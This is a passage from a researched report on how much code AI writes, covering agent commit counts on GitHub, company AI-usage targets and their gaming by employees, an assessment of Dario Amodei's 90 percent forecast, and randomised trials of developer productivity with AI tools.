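For the period since then, the main outside evidence is the marks that agents leave on public code. Claude Code made 180,000 of the 27.7 million public commits on GitHub in the week of 29 September 2025, or 0.7 percent, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026). By the week of 16 March 2026, it made 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5 percent, and all AI coding tools together made roughly 5 percent. The weekly total grew by 30 million between those weeks, and Claude Code's marked commits account for only 2.4 million of that growth. AI tools may have driven more of it, as AI Focus suspects, but the count leaves out AI-assisted commits that carry no marks.

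The most recent figures come from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which draws on a daily index of coding agents. On 30 November 2026, 17.5 percent of all new public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark. In a sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, 17.8 percent carried the mark of some agent. Another 7.4 percent came from bots that update software libraries, and excluding them would raise the agents' share to about 19 percent. For October, Amplifying also reports 30.1 percent across 32 programming languages. It does not explain the gap, which probably arises because the two counts cover different repositories.

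Amplifying's running total of marked commits and pull requests rose from 136.1 million on 28 August, when Amplifying (2026) published an earlier edition, to 225.8 million at the end of November. The agents' share of sampled pull requests went from 21 percent in August to 17.8 percent, but the August sample had only 600 pull requests, so the apparent drop could be due to chance.

The choice between commits and pull requests changes which product appears to lead. Claude Code has 188.2 million attributed commits, while OpenAI's agent Codex has none because it does not sign them. But Codex has opened 5.1 million pull requests and Claude Code 4.2 million, though Amplifying considers the Claude Code figure the least reliable in the comparison. The labels used to attribute work to an agent can also fail. In November, weekly counts for Google's agent Jules and GitHub's Copilot agent both fell by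 99 percent or more within four weeks. A change in how their work is labelled seems a likelier cause than two large products suddenly disappearing, though Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real.

Amplifying describes its counts as minimums, because much AI work carries no mark. For example, a squash merge, a common way of merging a pull request, combines its commits into one and can drop the agents' signatures. The counts are minimums for AI's involvement, but they can overstate how much of the text AI wrote, since a mark covers everything in the commit.

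Shares also vary widely between kinds of project. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined open-source packages that much other software relies on. Commits that declared AI assistance rose from 0.08 percent in August 2025 to 4.92 percent in July 2026, while those with an agent as author were at about 0.4 percent in both months. By contrast, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found signs of agents in 72 to 76 percent of 12,794 projects started since late August 2025. Among new projects that contained files for an agent, 42 percent had an agent's mark on more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 20 percent of older projects with such files. The sample included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which may favour heavy users of agents.

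The same study has some of the best evidence of unmarked AI work. The median commit without an agent's mark added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people had begun to write so much more by hand, and conclude that agents probably produced many of the apparently human commits.

Agents' commits also tend to be larger than people's, as the same group found in its earlier survey of 128,018 projects, *Agentic Much?* (2026). Agents' share of commits therefore usually understates their share of lines. If agents made a tenth of the commits and their commits were three times as long as people's, they would have written a quarter of the lines.

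### How the share can rise without more useful work

AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines a month by hand and has an agent add 9,000 lines of minor tools, each line worth a twentieth as much as one of hers. AI's share rises from zero to 90 percent, but the value of her output rises by 45 percent. Redwood Research made this argument about Anthropic and guessed that a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader objected that if the 90 percent referred to committed code, its quality must have fallen a lot, and that good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit. The objection is fair for careless code, but much weaker for code that works properly and serves a minor purpose.

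Wordier code has a similar effect, because extra comments and repeated passages count in full. If AI and people each do half of the work, and AI takes 150 lines to do what a person does in 100, AI's share of lines is 60 percent.

Companies can also raise the share by requiring engineers to use AI, as Coinbase's mandate suggests. Meta set targets for 2026 that differed between teams. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* reports from an internal document that Meta expected 65 percent of engineers in one organisation to write more than 75 percent of their committed code with AI in the first half of the year. People Matters describes that organisation as responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. If all its engineers wrote equal amounts of code, meeting the target would mean that AI helped write at least about 49 percent of the organisation's code. Another group, Scalable Machine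 Learning, aimed for 50 to 80 percent AI-assisted code, though a senior manager there added, "We are not tracking this via metrics."

By September 2026, agents were assisting with 93 percent of code changes at Meta, according to an internal memo described in 观点新媒体's *Meta调整AI绩效考核标准 取消Token使用量指标* (2026). In the memo, two executives told engineers that the company would not judge their impact by dashboards of AI adoption or by their use of tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. Cornelißen's *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (2026) reports, from other internal figures that Reuters obtained, that changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 percent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose 36 percent. This suggests that activity grew faster than results, but the difference is not all waste, because internal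 work can be useful without reaching users directly.

Some Amazon employees inflated their AI usage figures. The company wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and an internal leaderboard ranked staff by the tokens they consumed. Some had an agent called MeshClaw carry out unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in NeuronFeed's *Amazon employees tokenmaxxing to hit AI usage targets on internal leaderboards*. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it, according to Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. One person admitted to cheating after managers complained of too little AI use, according to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*.

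Amazon's accounts of the leaderboard are hard to reconcile. It told staff it was closing the leaderboard because it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. A spokesperson later described it as an unofficial test version that employees had built, and denied that Amazon tracks usage to judge performance, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*.

The episode shows that some employees will use AI only to raise their measured usage. A developer who must reach 75 percent can do the same by giving an agent small edits that would have been quicker to type. But token counts are easier to inflate than shares of merged code, because a pointless task uses tokens without anyone having to approve the result, so the episode doesn't show that Amazon's or any other company's share of AI-written code was false.

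### Why companies still count it

A target can also be useful. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's leaderboard was unhealthy, but he told Roytburg that most people will not try a new way of working without an incentive. A company that wants its engineers to learn to use agents can reasonably use the share to see whether they have started.

The share of merged lines is also far easier to collect than a measure of output. Repositories already hold the merged lines and many of the marks that agents leave on their code, whereas measuring a gain in output means estimating what the same people would have done without AI. For this reason Redwood Research, despite its criticism, considered the share worth tracking and thought it had some predictive value. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number and explain precisely what it included, which the June 2026 footnote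 partly does.

A series counted by the same rule throughout can show change reliably even if its level is wrong. The rise from 0.08 to 4.92 percent in critical packages almost certainly reflects wider use of AI, because a change in signing habits alone is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold increase. Comparing two companies is much harder, since one may count merged lines and the other every change an agent contributed to.

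## The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Dario Amodei's forecast is easier to check than most predictions executives made in 2025 because it had a definite number and a deadline only months away. He made it on 10 March, in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. Its president, Michael Froman, had asked whether AI would let people do more than before or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income.

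In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei answered with the example of programming, where he thought AI was making some of its fastest progress. He predicted that in three to six months the world would reach the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" ("I think we'll be there"). He raised only the possibility of AI writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, saying "we may be" in that world by then.

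He then said programmers would still have to specify what the program was for and the conditions it had to work under, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to code that others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. As long as AI was bad at some of these things, he expected it to make programmers more productive. He also expected AI to take over the remaining "little islands" eventually, but he gave no date.

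Some of the press coverage dropped the "may" from Amodei's forecast. In the summary of *‘I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern.’*, an article for Entrepreneur, Shibu (2025) wrote that, according to Amodei, AI "will write all code for software engineers within a year". The opening paragraph described AI as writing "every line of code" by then. The next paragraph quoted him correctly, but anyone who read only the summary would think he had made a much bolder forecast.

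### What would count as 90 percent

The three months ended on 10 June 2025, the six months on 10 September 2025 and the twelve months on 10 March 2026. Since Amodei gave a range of three to six months for the 90 percent forecast, its fair deadline is September 2025.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The context suggests he meant all software, because Froman had asked about employment in general and Amodei went on to say that the same thing would happen "in every industry". But he began the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's experience with its own engineers. Redwood Research judged the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone, and called this the charitable interpretation. It said the forecast looks substantially worse if it covers all professional software engineering.

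He also didn't say how to count. The usual measure would be lines of merged code, but counting all the code produced gives AI a larger share. Some people objected to counting lines at all. A scoring of the forecast on the forum LessWrong, in a thread headed *Dario Amodei*, rated it "False in the relevant sense", on the grounds that a simple script can produce any number of lines. A reader replied that lines are a poor measure of productivity but a natural measure of the amount of code. Amodei probably did mean lines, since he later restated the forecast as 90 percent "of the lines of code".

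### All software

If the forecast covered all software, it failed by a wide margin. In early September 2025, a few days before the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the forecast for a column titled *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Claude gave the forecast an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence. Another source for the column, Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, would not have been surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90 percent of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see and click on. He thought the share was much lower for the backend, the code that runs behind it.

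The figures that companies published around the deadline are better evidence, though flawed. Google put AI's share of its code at 30 percent in August 2025 and nearly half in October, and Coinbase put its own at about 40 percent in September. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared the forecast with Microsoft's April figure of 20 to 30 percent and found it nowhere near reality. All of these companies were promoting AI tools or ordering their staff to use them, so the industry average was probably lower. AI's share was therefore at least 40 percentage points short of 90 when the six months ended.

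The possibility Amodei raised for March 2026 did not happen either. AI's share of code at Google was about half in February 2026 and 75 percent in April. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, noted in January that many software companies outside the leading AI laboratories were reporting much lower shares than the laboratories. Nobody measures AI's share of all the world's code, but no published figure suggests that it had reached 90 percent by the end of 2026.

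### Anthropic's own code

The forecast is harder to judge on the narrower reading. The table shows what Anthropic, its staff and Redwood Research have said about how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes.

| Period | Share | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic, in June 2026 |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code "written at Anthropic" | Amodei |
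| October 2025 | 90%, "on many teams" | Not stated | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | Code across the company | Boris Cherny |
| January 2026 | 70 to 90% | Code across the company | An Anthropic spokesperson |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged lines | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the code | Anthropic |

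In September 2025, as the six months ended, Amodei put the share at "70, 80, 90%". He added that people had thought his forecast was false because Anthropic had not fired 90 percent of its engineers. As Redwood pointed out, 70 percent is very different from 90, so his estimate left open whether the forecast had come true, even though it suggested that it had.

Amodei went further in October, on stage with Marc Benioff at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams", Amodei answered, "not uniformly". The qualification matters because AI can write 90 percent of the code on many teams and a far smaller share across the company. If those teams produced 40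 percent of the company's code, and AI wrote 25 percent of the rest, its overall share would be 51 percent.

News reports mostly repeated the first answer and left out the second. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* gave the figure without qualification in its headline but limited it to "most teams" in the text. Redwood blamed Amodei for this more than the journalists, because he had made the strong claim first and never clearly withdrew it.

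Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines of code in October 2025, and that only a minority of teams were near 90 percent. The estimate drew on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check it at the time. Another employee had claimed at The Curve, a conference on AI, that the figure was 90 percent for the whole company, which Redwood considered plainly false.

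Anthropic's later figures support Redwood's main point, that Claude was not writing 90 percent of code across the company in October 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines merged in May. The company would presumably have written "more than 90" if it could. The share would then have been below 90 percent the previous October too, unless it had fallen while Claude became much more capable. The June figure doesn't show whether the October share was as low as 50 percent.

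The claims of January 2026 were also too high. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. He put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%", but a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70 and 90 percent, and that Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code. Cherny's company-wide figure was therefore too high even for Claude Code, though there is no reason to doubt what he wrote about his own work.

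The spokesperson gave the same range as Amodei had four months earlier. Claude's share was probably rising quickly in those months, so it is very unlikely that both statements were careful measurements of the same thing. Amodei may have included scripts and experiments, or he may have been guessing.

The newest figure comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator on 2 November, before selling shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the passages in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A company can face lawsuits over false statements in such a filing, so the figure is more trustworthy than a remark on stage. However, "contributions" is vaguer than "lines merged". If it means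 pull requests or commits, the figure is not directly comparable with the one for May.

If Redwood was right, Anthropic was roughly 40 points short on the count of merged lines at the September 2025 deadline. It passed 90 percent between May and September 2026, about eight to twelve months late. The real date may be somewhat earlier, because Anthropic counts auto-generated files and any line it cannot trace as not Claude's. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging code at eight times the 2024 rate. If Claude's share was exactly 80 percent, the remaining fifth alone was 1.6 times the total 2024 rate. Engineers had largely stopped typing code by then, so they are unlikely to have written all of that by hand.

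The forecast may have come true roughly on time by the broadest count, which covers all useful code. Redwood guessed that AI wrote close to 90 percent of that code in October 2025. But this count includes throwaway scripts, and few people who heard Amodei in March would have thought he meant those too.

Some individuals at Anthropic had AI writing "essentially all of the code" by March 2026, but the company as a whole did not. The spokesperson's range for January and the share of merged code for May both leave a sizeable portion that AI did not write. Amodei had only said this might happen, so it was not a failed prediction in the way that the 90 percent forecast was.

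### How much the miss should count

Redwood also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei as a forecaster. Amodei had not given a probability for the 90 percent forecast. (Earlier in the talk he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident, but in a different prediction, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.) Redwood therefore assumed that his middle estimate was 4.5 months and that he would have given about a 65 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within six months, which left 35 percent for what actually happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's post, had predicted that the share would not reach 90 percent in time, and guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei.

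A bit is a unit for comparing forecasts. One forecaster beats another by one bit by giving twice as high a probability to what happened:

Bits won = log₂ (winner's probability / loser's probability)

For example, a sceptic who gave an 80 percent chance that AI would miss the deadline, against Amodei's 35 percent, would have outscored him by log₂(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now think the sceptic about 70 percent likely to be the better guide. Even a sceptic who was certain of a miss would have outscored Amodei by only 1.5 bits. If AI had reached 90 percent on time, Amodei would have outscored the first sceptic by 1.7 bits. On this scoring, the miss is a fairly weak reason to trust his short-term forecasts less.

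The score depends on the 65 percent that Redwood inferred. If by "I think" Amodei meant slightly better than even odds, say 55 percent, the same sceptic would have won about 0.8 bits. The score also assumes the reading of the forecast most favourable to him. If the forecast was about all software, it was wrong by much more, and a scoring rule that accounted for the size of the error would penalise it more heavily.

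In October 2025, Greenblatt at Redwood expected Anthropic to reach 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei's forecast. This may also have been slightly too early. AI's share of Anthropic's merged code was still somewhere above 80 percent in May 2026, and the first published figure above 90 percent is for the eighteenth month after Amodei's forecast. Greenblatt had seven more months of evidence than Amodei and had talked to people inside the company, so even an error of a few months would show that the pace was hard to predict.

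Redwood objected less to the missed deadline than to how Amodei talked about it afterwards. Amodei had reasons to make the forecast look correct and AI progress look fast, and Anthropic's plans for handling AI's dangers depend partly on the public trusting what it reports about its models. Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple factual questions, unless something more official backs them up. He still trusted precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents. He also praised Amodei for making predictions that others could check, and worried that criticism like his own would discourage executives from making more.

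### Amodei's defence

Amodei gave his fullest defence of the forecast in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that AI writing 90 percent of code had "happened, at least at some places", namely at Anthropic and among many users of its models. He also called this "a very weak criterion", and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers.

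To show the difference, he set out a series of stages. AI first writes 90 percent of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and after that all of today's tasks. He thought engineers could find higher-level work managing the AI even then. He expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90 percent eventually, but only at the last stage.

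He was right that people had misunderstood what the forecast meant for jobs. In the March 2025 transcript, he lists the work that programmers would keep, and in October he told Benioff that a company with 90 percent of its code written by Claude would usually need just as many engineers. He had not predicted that programmers would lose their jobs, so their continued employment is not a reason to dismiss the forecast.

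Amodei's defence is weaker on scope and timing. He added the qualifier "at least at some places", which was not in the original forecast and makes the claim much easier to satisfy. Some small startup had very likely reached 90 percent before he made the forecast, as Garry Tan's figure for Y Combinator suggests. Amodei also told Patel that he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when it had been eleven. The later date would move the deadline from September to November or December 2025. He probably misremembered, but the error made the result look a little better than it was.

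Amodei's forecast has a stronger defense than the one he gave. When he spoke, Claude Code had been out for only a few weeks, and before its launch Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits. (The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because engineers used to copy code from a chatbot into their editors, which is hard to trace.) Anyone who simply projected that share forward would have predicted that AI would write very little of the company's code. Nineteen months after the launch, the company's figure was above 90 percent. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his, but he expected it about a year too early.

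Some who disagreed with Amodei expected far less. Arvind Krishna of IBM responded the same week that he thought AI would write 20 to 30 percent of code. If Google is representative of the industry, Krishna was much closer in August 2025, when AI's share of Google's code was 30 percent. By April 2026 it was 75 percent, 15 points below Amodei's number and at least 45 above Krishna's. Google is probably ahead of most companies, so this comparison favors Amodei more than an industry average would. But a manager who planned in March 2025 for AI to write at most 30 percent of the company's code for years would have made a worse mistake than one who believed Amodei and had to wait another year.

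Amodei made a later forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Nolan reports that he predicted the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which puts the end of that range in January 2027. Measuring the share of lines written by AI can't show whether this forecast comes true, because it covers all of an engineer's work and not only writing code.

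## Randomised trials of developers working with AI

Randomised trials test whether AI saves developers time by choosing at random which developers are allowed to use it, or on which tasks. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI. Comparing developers who choose to use AI with those who don't is not enough, because the two groups may also differ in skill or in the work they do.

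Speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speed-up of 1.0 means no change, and a lower value means AI slowed the work down. A developer who needs 50 percent less time works twice as fast, a speed-up of 2.0. Accounts of these trials often describe such a reduction in time as "50 percent faster", which makes large effects look smaller than they are.

### Early trials of code completion

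Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to the tool. Everyone had to write a simple JavaScript web server that passed 12 automatic tests, and faster work earned a higher fee. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction ran from 21 to 89 percent.

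Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, set a harder task for 96 engineers at Google in June and July 2024. Half of the engineers could use three of the company's AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code, and one that edits code on written instructions. All the engineers started from ten files of unfamiliar code and had to add a service for logging messages, then get all the tests to pass. They took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and past use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21 percent, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The interval around that estimate was wide, from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more.

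Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers' ordinary work instead of a set task. They analysed three experiments that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran between September 2022 and December 2023. Each company randomly assigned which developers got access to Copilot, or how soon, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised that number by 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent.

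The companies randomised the offer of Copilot, not its use, and many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the effect on developers who used the tool, Cui and colleagues divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their rates of use. For example, if the invited group completed 5 percent more pull requests and its rate of use was 20 percentage points higher, the estimated increase in users' output would be 25 percent (5 / 0.20). This method assumes that the invitation affected output only through use of the tool.

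Scaling up the effect also increases the noise. The estimates were 27 percent for Microsoft, 18 percent for Accenture and 54 percent for the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42 percent of the participants. Its estimate was a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a very large error, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21 percent.

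### METR's trial of early 2025

In July 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which studies the abilities of AI systems, published a trial with the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls this the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers. The three earlier trials all had authors who worked for companies that make the tools.

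The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, which on average were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that seemed likely to take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

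A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. Developers could use any AI tool or none on 136 tasks, and no generative AI on the other 110. Their main AI tool was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long they worked on each task, including any corrections after review.

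Developers described the tasks before random assignment, so the result could not look better just because AI lengthened the code, as it may have done here, or split the same work into more pull requests.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1.

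The equation includes the forecast time for each task to correct for chance differences between the two randomly assigned groups. Tasks where AI was allowed were slightly longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. A plain comparison of average times would therefore overstate the slowdown, showing that tasks took 34 percent longer when AI was allowed. With the correction, they took 19 percent longer (interval 2 to 39 percent), which is a speed-up of 0.84, where 1 means no change.

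### Expected, perceived and measured time

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. AI had actually increased their time by 19 percent, so a task that would take 100 minutes without it took 119. Outside experts expected larger savings than the developers did. The 34 economists METR asked predicted 39 percent, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent.

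The developers were wrong about AI's effect on how long tasks took, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

One possible reason is that working with AI felt easier. One developer said that it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. A developer may reasonably accept slower work if it is easier, but may also mistake the ease for speed.

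People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's developers with the freelancers who used Copilot in the 2022 trial. Those freelancers guessed that the tool had made them 35 percent more productive, when it had cut their time by more than half. The freelancers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35 percent on average. After more than an hour with Copilot, the first group had apparently learned very little about how much time it saved.

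Developers' own estimates are therefore poor evidence in either direction, though they seem to be too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of how researchers study coding assistants, found that results based on perception were more positive than objective measurements.

### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

The slowdown is puzzling because using AI was optional, and developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism partly explains it, since people who believe a tool saves time will keep using it when it doesn't. They examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including over-optimism. The other four were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of access to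 the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code. The evidence for any single cause is only suggestive, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

Usable screen recordings of 74 tasks give some idea of where the time went. The researchers labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write instructions, wait for output (about 4 percent of their time) and check and clean up the result (about 9 percent). They were also idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and did the work by hand.

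AI slowed developers more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks that needed little outside documentation. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps in saving code) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. People who have maintained a piece of code for years often know which line to change and why an odd-looking line has to stay. One developer described a line that the project needed for compatibility with older data, information the AI had no access to.

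### How firm the result is

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and the lower end of the interval, 2 percent longer, is close to no effect. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced the 19 percent exactly, but a method designed for small numbers of developers gave an interval from just below zero to 42 percent longer. The 19 percent averages proportional changes, so a short task counts as much as a long one. Lijo estimates that total hours rose by 24 percent.

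The developers thought AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. The data are strong evidence against a saving that large, but only moderate evidence that AI slowed them down. According to Lijo, the standard error of β in METR's equation is 0.080. The estimate of β is about two standard errors from no effect and about five from a 20 percent saving.

The average also shows little about how AI affected individual tasks. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

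Another objection is that the developers lacked practice with the tools. Although 93 percent had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 44 percent had used Cursor. Those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made no clear difference. The original analysis did show a speed-up for the one developer with more than 50 hours on Cursor, which suggested that the skill might take a long time to learn. But a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later corrected their reported Cursor experience to more than 100 hours before the study. Counting both developers reduces the speed-up from about 25 percent to roughly zero. Data from two developers is too little to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would help.

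Becker and colleagues checked for several faults in the experiment. Times measured from screen recordings showed a 25 percent slowdown, almost the same as the 24 percent from self-reported times on the same tasks. Developers who completed all their assigned tasks were 21 percent slower with AI, so abandoned tasks don't explain the result. Hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry, but this was equally true with and without AI.

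The developers knew their code well, which limits where the result applies but does not make it wrong. Becker and colleagues say it is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they do not claim that their participants represent most software developers. Still, companies like Google and Microsoft have many large, old codebases and many people who know them well, so the result is relevant to the executives' claims.

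The most important limitation is now the age of the AI models. The developers mostly used the best models then available, but they did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. They had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change by itself, although it tended to leave out documentation and tests or break the project's style rules.

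### METR's second experiment

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with a larger group and newer tools. METR (2026) reports data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. As before, developers described their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

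AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase), a speed-up of about 1.2 times. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase), a speed-up of 1.04 times. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

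METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Its main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which affected who took part, which tasks they submitted and which they finished.

### How the experiment could miss AI's largest gains

By late 2025, many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. One participant compared working without them to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. More developers than before declined to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI, and the lower pay gave them less reason to agree. If those who refused were the ones who gained most from AI, the average gain among those who took part would be lower than among developers in general.

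Of the developers who did join, between 30 and 50 percent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. Using AI on everything would reduce her total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30 percent. But if she submits only the six tasks on which AI doesn't help, the experiment will correctly find that AI saves no time on them. Randomly assigning those six tasks can't correct for this, because the four tasks on which AI saves time aren't in the experiment.

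Some developers also finished fewer of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose five such tasks would take 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 hours, an average of 3, and similar tasks take an average of 2 hours with AI, so AI saves a third of the time. If the developer gives up on the nine-hour task, the average without AI drops to 1.5 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 33 percent longer. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts corrects part of this error, unless the abandoned task turned out much harder than forecast.

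Agents also make it harder to know how long a task took, because a developer can work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose she spends 10 minutes giving instructions, does other work for 40 minutes, and then checks the result for 20. She could report 70 minutes or 30. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the first figure means AI made it take 17 percent longer, and the second means AI halved the time. This problem can bias the estimate in either direction, unlike missing tasks, which mostly make AI's benefits look smaller.

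METR concludes that its estimates are likely a lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. This conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and METR's first trial showed that they can be badly wrong about AI's effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, gives the conclusion some support. It estimated that AI reduced time by 6 percent across the whole sample, by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. Developers' expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, though the analysis doesn't estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups of tasks.

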